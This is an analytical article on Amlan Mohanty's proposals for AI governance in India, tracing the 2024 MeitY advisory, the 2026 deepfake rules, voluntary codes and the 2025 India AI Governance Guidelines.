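# Amlan Mohanty on AI regulation and AI safety institutes in India

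## Who is Amlan Mohanty, and what debate did he enter?

Amlan Mohanty is an Indian technology lawyer and policy adviser. He writes about how India should govern artificial intelligence, including whether it needs a dedicated AI law, how voluntary rules could change what companies do, and what a national body for testing AI models should work on. He has worked on these subjects as a company employee, a consultant and a think-tank researcher, and he sat on the committee that drafted the government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025. Since April 2026 he has led policy work in India for Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models.

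### Career and disclosures

Mohanty studied arts and law at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, where he was chief editor of the *Indian Journal of Law and Technology*. He worked at Indian law firms before joining Google, where he led public policy and government affairs in India on privacy, content regulation, competition and AI. He has also helped the Indian government develop policies on digital privacy, online content and telecoms. These details come from his Carnegie Endowment staff profile, *Amlan Mohanty*. CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026) gives the dates of his Google post as 2018 to 2022.

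After Google, he went independent. On his personal website, Mohanty describes his own practice, Qualia Consulting, and a role as senior adviser to the advisory firm Flint Global. Alongside the consulting, he was a fellow at Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he led its work on AI policy. He was a non-resident fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and an associate research fellow at the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He also taught a course on AI policy at his old law school. The Carnegie Endowment's current *Amlan Mohanty* page states that he is no longer with Carnegie India.

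For several years Mohanty advised paying clients on technology policy while publishing research on what that policy should be. In *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, a 2025 paper for CeRAI, he discloses that he consults for organisations that might gain from its conclusions. He does not name them, but refers readers to a fuller statement on his website. The paper is based partly on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous experts.

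Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) reports in *Explained* that Anthropic hired Mohanty in April 2026 as head of policy and external affairs for India. His job includes building relations with government, industry and civil society and contributing to discussions of AI governance, according to Digital Terminal's *Anthropic Names Amlan Mohanty to Lead India Policy*. The article adds that India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude.ai service. His 2024 paper on AI regulation, his 2025 paper on self-regulation and the government guidelines all appeared before he took the post.

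### How much force should the rules have?

People in the Indian debate disagree about how much legal force any new AI rules should have, though few argue that AI should be exempt from the law altogether. They sort the options into three categories. Self-regulation means rules that companies adopt voluntarily and that no court can enforce. Co-regulation means rules that industry and government develop or supervise together. Binding regulation means rules that the state makes and can enforce in law, such as the European Union's AI Act.

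Mohanty has drawn the line between self-regulation and co-regulation in two different places. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a 2024 Carnegie India paper, Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu class a scheme as co-regulation when government takes a more active part by "developing, recognizing, endorsing, or implementing standards". In the 2025 paper, Mohanty lets officials start, help draft and endorse a code, and still counts it as self-regulation so long as companies can freely decline it and face no civil or criminal penalty for breaking it. The same government-backed code could therefore be co-regulation under the 2024 definition and self-regulation under the 2025 one. The difference matters because Mohanty and Sahu advise against co-regulation of AI in India until the model has worked in other fields, while Mohanty's 2025 proposal is for government to be closely involved in self-regulation.

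### Two signals in 2023

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on technology regulation in India, is at the centre of the dispute. It relies mainly on the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's principal law on online services. Much of the Act concerns the "intermediary", which PSA Legal's *Analysis* summarises as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for another person. Intermediaries include search engines, web hosts, internet providers and social media platforms. The Act shields them from liability for what their users post if they carry out certain checks, known as due diligence, which the government sets out in the IT Rules of 2021.

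In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of the technology's growth. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed statute for the digital economy, that included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". Mohanty and Sahu cited both as evidence that the government was moving back and forth between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one. Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, who opposed a hurried AI law, similarly wrote that August that India's position had "swung between extremes". *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Mehra, 2023) dated the change to two months after the April statement.

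The two signals can be reconciled, since a government can decline to write a general AI law and still want rules for dangerous uses inside a wider statute. But a company planning a product in India could not tell from them which uses would count as high-risk, or when any duties would begin. The Digital India Act, which might have settled this, never appeared. In March 2024 lawyers expected a draft for consultation that July. Later, the University of Essex's *Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work* still described a draft as likely to appear soon. By November 2024 MeitY was weighing amendments to the IT Act instead, which would take less time than a new statute.

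The government was also funding faster AI development. In March 2024 it launched the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with an initial budget of 10,300 crore rupees (about $1.3 billion) for computing power, foundation models, datasets, AI skills training, and "safe and trusted" AI. In interviews with Mohanty and Sahu, industry representatives often cited the programme's goals as a reason to avoid strict rules.

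### The March 2024 advisory

The dispute became public after Google's Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, called the answer a violation of Indian IT law. Rediff's *AI Advisory* places the ministry's next step directly after that controversy. A general election was also weeks away, and MeitY had already written to platforms about deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) in December 2023.

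On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent intermediaries and "platforms" a two-page letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The sentence that caused the trouble required anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to users on the "Indian Internet" to get the explicit permission of the Government of India. The letter set no test of reliability, no procedure for applying and no deadline for an answer. A cautious lawyer could have read the requirement as covering every large language model, since they all make mistakes.

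The advisory quickly drew criticism. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. Sinha (2024) described it as "a rushed foray into AI regulation" in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. Experts also warned that a permission requirement would hold back startups and objected to the undefined terms, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

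Ministers then tried to limit the letter through public statements. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that it applied to large platforms, not startups, and defended permission and labelling as an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. On 4 March Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, said the letter was aimed at the biggest social media companies and was not binding. The letter was addressed to everyone and contained neither limit.

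On 15 March MeitY withdrew it and issued a replacement. The table shows both versions, based on the ministry's first letter and a comparison by the law firm AZB & Partners.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untested or unreliable models | Government permission, plus a label warning that output may be wrong | Warning label only |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users create or share content that breaks the IT Act or the content rules under it | Same duty, extended to all other laws in force |
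| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | No change |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | A label or permanent metadata that can help trace the source | Still required |
| Notice to users | Warn users of the consequences of unlawful content | No change |
| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | No report |
| Start date | Immediate | Immediate |

The ministry retreated less than the headlines suggested. It dropped the requirements to get permission and file a status report, but kept the rest and expanded the duty on unlawful content. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) points out that the ministry still did not define "bias", "discrimination" or "platform", did not write the ministers' exemption for startups into the text, and did not say which labels or watermarks would suffice, at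 a time when people could easily remove watermarks.

AZB's lawyers thought the advisory was not legally binding, because the ministry had phrased it as a recommendation and had not issued it under an applicable provision of the IT Act. Yet in its first letter, dated 1 March, the ministry demanded compliance "with immediate effect" and reminded companies that breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules could lead to prosecution. The penalties came from existing law, not from the advisory, but a small company without specialist lawyers might well have missed the distinction. IAPP describes the replacement advisory as expanding the consequences of non-compliance to include prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws. That overstates the change, since the first letter already carried a similar warning.

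### Why did the government reverse itself?

Mohanty and Sahu attribute the changes of direction to disagreement within the government. They say MeitY prefers a "light touch", relying on existing law and voluntary measures and adding binding rules only where there is a demonstrated need. Others in government want it to do more. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had co-written a paper calling for "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official involved in framing AI policy told Mohanty and Sahu that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. Another agency's influence may explain the March advisory, which one official suggested to them was not MeitY's own idea.

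That last remark is the most striking evidence and also the weakest. It comes from one of seventeen anonymous interviewees, and Mohanty and Sahu do not name the agency or say where the official worked. Other evidence points to the ministry. The letter was on MeitY letterhead and signed by a MeitY scientist, and the ministry's junior minister defended it in public. AZB & Partners, relying on press reports, trace the recommendations to discussions inside MeitY about the Digital India Act. Both accounts could be partly true, since pressure from elsewhere after the Gemini answer could have pushed the ministry to send out ideas it was already working on. The wider claim that officials disagreed about how far to regulate is better supported, because it rests on published documents as well as interviews.

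Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took a kinder view and saw the issue and withdrawal of the advisory as a sign of the government's agility. The ministry did correct its most criticised demand, the permission requirement, within two weeks. "Nimble" is a generous word for this, though, because the requirement had come into force on the day it was announced.

CeRAI, Mohanty's research centre at IIT Madras, was more sympathetic to the first advisory than most of the industry was. Its paper *Beyond the AI Advisory* called the 1 March letter "timely", given the number of generative AI tools already in use and the coming election. It described the back and forth that followed as "unfortunate" and called for a more consultative, longer-term approach. This was the centre's position, not necessarily Mohanty's. In their November 2024 paper, he and Sahu write that the advisory "jolted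 the industry", and they treat it mainly as a symptom of the government's "fragmented approach".

By 2025, Mohanty was citing the replacement advisory of 15 March as an example of how a government can introduce self-regulation through an existing legal instrument. The advisory meets one of his conditions for self-regulation, since no court could enforce it as such. It fits badly with his condition that companies join freely and without coercion, because the ministry expected every platform in the country to comply immediately and reminded them about prosecution, which did not obviously leave them a choice.

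The ministry has since proposed changes to the IT Rules to strengthen intermediaries' compliance with its clarifications, advisories and directions. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), issued in March 2026, set a deadline of 14 April for comments on the draft. The changes would bring future advisories closer to binding regulation.

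## Does India need a new law for AI?

In November 2024 Mohanty and Sahu argued that India did not need a comprehensive AI law "at least for now". They recommended self-regulation for a limited period, at least the next six to twelve months, and wanted the government to have legal powers ready to use once harm appeared. Those powers would have to come from legislation, probably an amendment to the IT Act. Their position therefore requires some new law, though far less than the European Union's AI Act.

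They drew on policy documents, several months of discussions, and seventeen anonymous interviews with senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They reported broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that a general AI law would be premature, and none of the industry representatives wanted one. But they also described a group of lawyers who thought India needed a separate law to deal with unintended harms as AI spread. They did not say how many interviewees held each view, so the interviews are good evidence of the arguments people were making but weaker evidence of a consensus.

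### From risks to rules

Mohanty and Sahu argue that the government should use coercive rules only for a stated purpose, usually to correct a market failure, such as when a company does not pay for the damage it causes or customers cannot tell what they are buying. They would rather the government address a specific problem, such as deepfakes, or one part of the supply chain, such as training data, than regulate the technology itself. One expert compared regulating AI to regulating operating systems.

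They also distinguish harm, which has already happened, from risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. They want rules based on risk, but they want officials to estimate that risk from evidence of harm gathered in India. They found no Indian classification built on such evidence. Their own table lists thirteen risks, ranging from privacy violations and job losses to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. They then propose five categories for regulators to study:

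- malicious uses, such as harmful AI-generated content that violates someone's rights or threatens public order
- algorithmic discrimination, which can come from unreliable or unrepresentative data
- transparency failures, where people cannot find out how a system makes decisions or what data its developer used
- systemic risks, where sectors such as finance and healthcare depend on a small number of AI systems
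- loss of control over autonomous systems that lack human oversight.

Finally, they sort problems by the legal response each one needs.

| Response | When it is appropriate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | There is no evidence of market failure, existing law or industrial policy is enough, or the need is not pressing | Misleading adverts for AI products, job losses, superintelligence |
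| Clarification or targeted amendment | Guidance or a small legal change would deal with the risk | Deepfakes |
| New rules | Consumers need protection or a market failure needs correcting | A right to compensation for misuse of AI, a right to object to automated decisions, transparency duties for certain systems |

The rules in the last row go well beyond voluntary measures. A right to object to automated decisions, for instance, could let someone challenge a bank's use of an algorithm to refuse them a loan. Mohanty and Sahu suggested considering these rules but did not draft them.

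The sorting depends on a gap analysis, a systematic check of which AI harms existing law covers and which it misses. They gave only examples and asked the government to do the full analysis, which one legal expert thought would take six to twelve months. Their example of biased recruitment software shows why the full analysis matters. They list four statutes that could apply to it, yet elsewhere they name algorithmic discrimination as an area for new rules. These positions can both be right, because the four statutes deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Software that marked down applicants for their religion or home language could fall outside all of them.

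### The case for a light touch

Mohanty and Sahu give three reasons for restraint: economic opportunity, the cost of regulation and weak state capacity.

On opportunity, they cite a government expectation that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. A report commissioned by Google, Mohanty's former employer, put the value of AI adoption at 33.8 trillion rupees or more by 2030. They also cite researchers who count missing out on AI as a risk in itself for developing countries. But the two forecasts estimate AI's potential total value, not how much of it a particular rule would destroy. A duty to tell people that an algorithm had assessed them might reduce that value very little.

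Nobody had estimated what an AI law would cost Indian businesses, so Mohanty and Sahu turned to Europe, where the European Commission put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion. They acknowledge that this is small beside the EU's GDP (between 0.01% and 0.02%, on their figures). The estimate does not show that regulation would be too expensive for India. The burden on small firms could still be heavy, though, and Indian companies were already preparing for a new data protection law. Executives also spoke of "psychological costs", pointing to a 1961 law on apprentices that gives officials wide discretion to impose fines. Mohanty and Sahu accept that timely rules can help business, as some people say the IT Act did for Indian e-commerce, and that delay can deprive people of rights and freedoms, a loss that is hard to quantify.

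The argument from state capacity is stronger. Interviewees said the government lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, issued guidance late or unclearly, enforced rules inconsistently, and gave people poor ways to complain. The March 2024 advisory, which left terms undefined, is an example of unclear guidance. A government with these problems would struggle to administer a complex AI statute, but it would also struggle to apply the existing laws that a light-touch approach relies on, because the same ministries and regulators would do the work. Mohanty and Sahu therefore recommend building capacity as well as holding back on rules. They suggest an AI safety institute to provide expertise, and either more resources for MeitY or a new regulator to handle enforcement.

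The minimum of twelve months ended in November 2025. In July 2026, MeitY's secretary said the government would begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* (2026).

### A deepfake of a private person

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a fake sexual video of a woman he knows and posts it on a social media platform. Mohanty and Sahu list laws that apply when someone circulates a deepfake without the subject's permission. The table applies them to this case. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) is India's criminal code.

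| Provision | What it covers | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| IT Act section 66D and BNS section 319 | Cheating by impersonation | Applies if he uses the fake to trick someone, for example to get money from her relatives. Humiliating her may not be enough. |
| IT Act section 67A | Sexually explicit material online | Applies to posting the video |
| IT Act section 67B | Sexual material showing children | Applies only if the video shows a child |
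| BNS section 356 | Defamation | Applies if the video harms her reputation |
| IT Act section 79, with Rule 3 of the IT Rules | Due diligence by intermediaries | The platform can lose its protection from liability if it fails to do the checks |

The man can clearly be prosecuted if the police can identify him. If the platform neglects its duties, it loses its protection under Section 79, but someone must still show that it broke another law before it can be held liable for hosting the video.

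The company behind the AI tool is the hardest to classify. The IT Act treats online services as intermediaries, which handle other people's content, or as publishers. An image generator takes a user's instructions and produces something new, so it fits neither category well. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the definitions were "being stretched too thin". The digital rights group SFLC.in later went further, arguing in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* that generative AI platforms are not intermediaries, and that the government would have to amend the Act itself, not just the rules under it, to include them. Two companies may also be involved if a startup built the tool on another firm's model. How the law divides responsibility between them matters a good deal in India, where, as one founder pointed out, companies compete mainly by building applications.

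This is why Mohanty and Sahu put deepfakes in the middle row of their classification. They thought existing law broadly covered the harm but wanted regulators to say who had to comply and when they would be liable.

They were somewhat reassured that the courts had so far been content to apply existing law. But the few Indian cases mostly concerned public figures. A film star can usually afford to go to court quickly, while a private person whose video is spreading overnight needs the platform to remove it within hours, whatever a judge might later decide.

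### What did the February 2026 rules add?

MeitY's amendments to the IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, set much shorter deadlines. They also created a legal category, "synthetically generated information", for realistic audio and visual material made or altered by computer that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. The category excludes AI-written text, routine editing, good-faith document creation and accessibility tools.

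Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main duties:

- **Removal:** Platforms have two hours to deal with sexual imagery, impersonation and morphed images, down from 24. They have three hours to comply with a court order or government notice about unlawful content, down from 36.
- **Labels and provenance:** Lawful synthetic media must carry a clear label and, where feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the computer resource behind it. Platforms must not let users remove either.
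- **Prevention:** Services that offer tools for making synthetic media must take technical measures to stop users creating unlawful content.
- **Large platforms:** Those with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content and must check the answers.

A company that neglects these duties can lose its protection from liability for users' content. The three-hour limit covers more than AI-generated content and deepfakes, although News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, presented it as a deadline for those. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes it as covering government and court orders generally, and the German broadcaster DW notes that the authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal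 under any Indian law.

The rules give the woman in the example a faster way to get the video taken down. She may also learn who made it, since the rules allow a platform to disclose an offender's identity to the victim. The labels help her less, because a viewer who knows that a sexual video is fake can still share it. The Indian non-profit IT for Change raised this problem in its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025), where it called labels and user declarations inadequate against content that goes viral.

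The toolmaker's position is still uncertain. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, points out in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that the wording on tools might be broad enough to include AI developers. But the duty applies to "intermediaries", so in practice it falls on the platforms that host the content. MeitY's targeted amendment was the kind of response Mohanty and Sahu recommended for deepfakes, but it did not settle the question of liability they had raised.

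Free-expression groups had other complaints. Gupta (2025), in *India’s New IT Rules on Deepfakes Threaten to Entrench Online Censorship*, warned that the October 2025 draft would lead platforms to remove lawful posts to protect themselves, and that it had no exemption for satire, journalism or art. MeitY then narrowed the draft to exclude text and routine editing, and dropped a requirement that labels cover at least 10% of an image. It did not add an exemption for satire or journalism.

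WITNESS welcomed the narrowing but objected that platforms would have to rely on detection tools that often mistake real footage for fake, and that users would get no notice or appeal. It also opposed disclosing users' identities to private complainants without a court order. That provision helps the woman find the man who made the video, but someone could also use it to unmask a journalist by filing a false complaint.

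The largest measured effect of the amendments so far comes from a provision that is not specific to AI. Large platforms must now use automated tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on government orders. Sinha (2026) reports in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated matching of identical copies, not to more government orders.

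That total does not show how many of the posts were lawful. The Congress party's youth wing gives some harmless-looking examples in a petition to the Delhi High Court, which says Meta blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations that featured Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. The legal news site LiveLaw has also challenged the matching rule, after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Meta opposes the Congress petition, and the case resumes on 18 January 2027.

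This suggests a weakness in the three-way classification. Mohanty and Sahu rank responses by how much new law they involve, but a short amendment can restrict people more than a long statute. MeitY made these changes through rules under an existing Act, so Parliament did not have to debate and pass a bill. WITNESS says the draft the ministry released for public consultation did not include the provisions on filtering and identity disclosure.

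### Does the government have to wait for evidence of harm?

Some AI harms are harder to see than a deepfake, whose victim can usually point to the video. One expert told Mohanty and Sahu about a hospital that collected sensitive health data for a diagnosis, then reused it to train AI models without the patient's knowledge. They present this as an example of how privacy rules based on consent "break down completely" with AI.

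On paper, the law already covers the case. They list the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 as applying to the use of personal data for training without consent, so a gap analysis that only matched harms to statutes would find no gap. But patients who do not know what happened to their data cannot complain about it, and a regulator could mistake the lack of complaints for a lack of harm. Transparency duties would help produce the missing evidence, which is a reason to introduce them early. In his 2025 paper, Mohanty suggests that voluntary codes could be particularly important for data used in medical diagnosis. However, a hospital with something to hide could decline to join one. Mohanty also reports industry fears that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and create security weaknesses.

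Waiting for evidence before regulating is harder to justify for catastrophic risks, because the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. In 2024, Mohanty and Sahu saw no pressing need for rules on superintelligence. They included loss of control among their five priorities, but the case they cited was a failure of human oversight, in which a Spanish police algorithm rated a woman as safe before her husband killed her. It did not involve an AI system that people could not stop.

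In 2025 Mohanty again wrote that superintelligence might need no regulation at this stage, because the risks were unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. But he said chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI "will likely require binding rules", because risks differ in their urgency and likelihood of causing harm. The 2024 paper had mentioned such weapons only as an example of a national security risk. Mohanty did not cite a past attack, so he does not treat past harm as a condition for every binding rule. The case for waiting on superintelligence therefore has to rest on how unclear the risk is as well as on the absence of incidents.

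Mohanty and Sahu's best reply is their proposal for standby powers. If there were evidence of market failure, the government could require any class of companies to test their models, submit to audits or keep humans in control, without waiting for a new Act of Parliament. This would work reasonably well for harms that appear early and often, such as those from deepfakes.

Whether these powers could help prevent a single catastrophe depends on what evidence the government needs before using them. Officials might prevent a biological attack if they could act on a laboratory test showing that a model could help someone make the weapon, but not if they had to wait until there were victims. Mohanty and Sahu do not say what evidence they would require, or who would check the government's judgement.

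## Can voluntary rules for AI companies work, and has India kept to them?

A government that avoids binding rules needs another way to influence AI companies. Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation in 2024, and Mohanty's 2025 paper for IIT Madras explained how it could work. His anonymous interviews with people in government, industry and civil society show what they wanted from voluntary rules. The interviews are much weaker evidence that such rules change what companies do, and Mohanty gives no measurements of that.

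### What counts as self-regulation?

Mohanty thinks people often confuse self-regulation with co-regulation, so he sets five conditions for it:

- Companies join freely. The government may offer incentives but may not use legal authority to compel them.
- No court can enforce the rules.
- Companies that break the rules face no civil or criminal penalty, though they may face administrative consequences or expulsion from an industry body.
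- The rules are flexible and suit the particular companies and sectors they cover.
- Government and civil society take part alongside industry.

The condition about government and civil society is hard to reconcile with his own examples. He counts a company's internal AI principles as self-regulation, although the company writes them alone and nobody outside supervises them. The condition works better as advice on making a scheme credible than as part of a definition.

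He then describes three types of self-regulation, which can overlap.

| Type | Who writes it | Example | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company principles | The company itself | Responsible AI principles at Google or Infosys | Low, because there is no outside oversight |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies, governments, industry bodies or civil society, often together | The Seoul AI Business Pledge | Low to medium, and higher if a government helped develop them |
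| Voluntary standards | Standards bodies, regulators or government agencies | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Depends on the level of detail and who issues the standard |

Mohanty expects companies to take a voluntary standard from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, more seriously than one from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. The Reserve Bank and MeitY can assert statutory powers and push for new legislation. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary rule in large part because a binding one could come next.

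### How would the codes change behaviour?

Mohanty wants the government to start the process, because companies happy with the status quo have little reason to act without a clear signal. Officials would then help draft the code, settle disputes between Indian and foreign companies, stop a few large companies from taking over the process, and endorse the result. He suggests beginning with a few "anchor firms". Every company would eventually meet a common minimum standard, and those with riskier products would make further commitments.

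Suppose a startup sells an AI tool that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It signs a code and promises to test the tool on patients from different regions. In return, it becomes eligible for public hospital contracts and an IndiaAI Mission grant. It also gets access to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules. Mohanty also suggests cloud computing credits from investors, simple software tools to make compliance cheaper, and public recognition.

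Nobody can fine the startup if it skips the tests, so others have to put pressure on it. The startup would publish a transparency report and seek certification from an independent auditor, while competitors and patient groups watched for broken promises. Regulators or members of Parliament could call it to a hearing. Mohanty also wants companies to write their commitments into their internal policies and, where possible, build them into the product.

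These checks vary a lot in strength. The company decides what goes into its own transparency report, and a competitor cannot see whether the company skipped a test. An auditor could notice the missing test, but only if the company gave it access to the records.

Mohanty accepts that incentives become harder to design as more companies join, since a reward that attracts a small startup may not interest a multinational. Starting with a few anchor firms makes this easier but leaves out smaller companies at first.

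His interviewees also disagreed about which uses of AI the codes should cover. Some wanted to start with low-risk uses, where mistakes do less damage and companies can learn what works. Others pointed out that low-risk uses already have responsible AI practices, and that companies have more reputation to lose when a high-risk use goes wrong. Mohanty found that opinion leaned towards starting with low-risk uses and expanding gradually. This is the safer way to experiment, but success with a customer service chatbot would be little evidence that the same code could govern the tuberculosis tool.

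### Is a pledge still voluntary if public contracts depend on it?

Mohanty rules out coercion, yet he suggests making a voluntary code a condition for public contracts and IndiaAI grants. This would leave some companies less choice than others. One that sells a chatbot to consumers could ignore the code and lose little. The tuberculosis startup might have no customers except public hospitals, and would then have to sign the code or close.

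The pledge is not voluntary for a company that depends on a hospital that requires it. There is still a good argument for strict procurement rules, because any customer can set conditions on what it buys, and a hospital should want proof that a diagnostic tool works.

If the hospital only asks whether a bidder has signed the code, a company that later breaks its promises may face no legal consequence. The hospital could sue if it wrote those promises into the contract. For that contract at least, the scheme would then fail Mohanty's test, which is that no court can enforce it, but it would probably protect patients better.

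The government may soon have an easy way to impose such conditions. In October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said the government would select a panel of companies eligible to bid to supply AI systems to its departments, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The newspaper does not mention a voluntary code among the requirements.

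### Does government drafting turn it into co-regulation?

It does under the 2024 definition, but not under the 2025 one as long as the law does not require anyone to follow the code. Mohanty and Sahu urged caution because co-regulation had yet to prove itself in other fields, and changing the definition does not remove that reason.

Some of the evidence for that caution is in the 2025 paper. Mohanty thinks it is too early for an AI self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that enforces a code on its members. Such bodies in online gaming, digital media and streaming had problems with the government. Some proposed bodies had no clear legal authority, and people saw those in gaming as having too much power over who could enter the market.

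A code that nobody enforces does not need legal authority, so the lack of it is largely no longer a problem. The gatekeeping problem could return if the state considers compliance with the code when buying from companies, because whoever judges compliance would also influence who can sell to the state.

Mohanty argues for government drafting because government-led codes tend to represent more points of view and are therefore more likely to succeed. His evidence comes from the expert interviews. A comparison of how companies behaved under government-led and industry-led codes would be more convincing.

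### A step towards law, or an alternative to it?

In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu recommended starting with self-regulation for a limited period. In 2025 Mohanty wrote that it should not be considered "a precursor to binding rules", and called it a comprehensive approach to reducing risk in its own right.

Much of the 2025 paper supports the opposite view. He says voluntary codes can give policymakers evidence for future rules, and he reports a "tacit understanding" that the government will introduce binding rules if the codes or the market fails.

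A more modest claim is consistent with both papers, namely that a voluntary code can be worth having even if no law follows. If a code leads a company to test its recruitment software for caste bias and fix what it finds, applicants benefit whatever Parliament does later.

The difference still affects how a code should work. If officials want evidence for a future law, they need companies to report failures in a common format. But companies that expect their reports to justify new regulation have a reason to report fewer failures. Mohanty does not resolve this conflict.

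### What do the critics say?

Mohanty reports two main objections to self-regulation from civil society groups. They see it as self-serving, and they doubt that it will change harmful behaviour when nobody can hold companies to account. They point to existing problems with personal data and bias against marginalised groups, and say companies reveal little about how they handle these risks in each country. Many of the critics accept that voluntary rules can be useful, but only alongside binding ones.

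To address accountability, he proposes the reports, audits and hearings described above. He relies on government and civil society involvement to stop companies from writing rules that suit only themselves. He also says that voluntary commitments can coexist with other kinds of regulation, which concedes much of what the critics want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The critics want binding rules alongside the codes, while Mohanty would generally wait for evidence that such rules are needed.

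Indian officials told Mohanty that global principles were not enough, and that companies should address bias involving caste, religion and language. Executives replied that bias and hate speech were hard to detect across many languages, that local changes disrupted product plans, and that they had "commitment fatigue" from signing so many frameworks. They asked for more incentives and for Indian datasets to test against. Those requests are reasonable, but a voluntary code is weakest here because the work is expensive and the people it protects may not be the company's most profitable customers.

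### The 2025 Guidelines

In January 2025 MeitY published a draft report on AI governance. An advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser had set up the subcommittee that wrote it. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. That July it formed a committee to review them and write the final version, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

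Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee. Besides Ravindran and Mohanty, the members were:

- Abhishek Singh, Kavita Bhatia and Abhishek Aggarwal of MeitY
- Kalika Bali and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI
- Avinash Agarwal of the Department of Telecommunications
- Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog
- Rahul Matthan of the law firm Trilegal
- Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT.

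None of the eleven was listed as representing a consumer, labour or digital rights group, which is a weakness by Mohanty's own standard for a credible scheme.

The committee adapted seven principles from an earlier Reserve Bank report: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The most contentious is "innovation over restraint", which the committee applied only where other things are equal. They rarely are when a regulator is deciding about a medical tool, but the principle still requires whoever wants a restriction to justify it.

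The committee also proposed two new bodies. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank would continue to enforce the rules in their own sectors.

The committee concluded from its assessment of the risks that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, but it wanted changes to existing laws and called a review of the gaps urgent. One example was the law against using prenatal tests to select a baby's sex, because someone could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that analyses medical scans.

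The committee also wanted to amend the IT Act to specify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. It thought the Act's protection for intermediaries would probably not cover many systems that generate or modify content. This comes closer to settling the legal position of the company behind a deepfake tool, though the committee could only recommend the change. It favoured graded liability, under which a company's responsibility depends on what it does, the risk involved and how careful it has been.

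The table compares the 2025 Guidelines with Mohanty's earlier proposals. Proposals marked 2024 come from his paper with Sahu, and those marked 2025 come from Mohanty's self-regulation paper.

| Subject | Earlier proposal | 2025 Guidelines | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | 2024: not needed for now | Not needed at this stage, with new laws possible in the long term | Match |
| Gap analysis | 2024: the government should do one | A short-term priority | Match |
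| Risk assessment | 2024 and 2025: use evidence of harm in India | The same, supported by a national database of AI incidents | Match |
| Accountability without penalties | 2025: transparency reports, internal policies, certification, peer monitoring, built-in technical measures, hearings | The same six tools | Match |
| Technical advice | 2025: an advisory council | The Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Close match |
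| Rewards for joining | 2025: public contracts, grants, sandboxes, technical help, recognition | Sandboxes, technical help, recognition and venture capital | Partial match |
| New individual rights | 2024: consider compensation for AI misuse and a right to object to automated decisions | Possible if existing law fails, with data portability as an example | Partial match |
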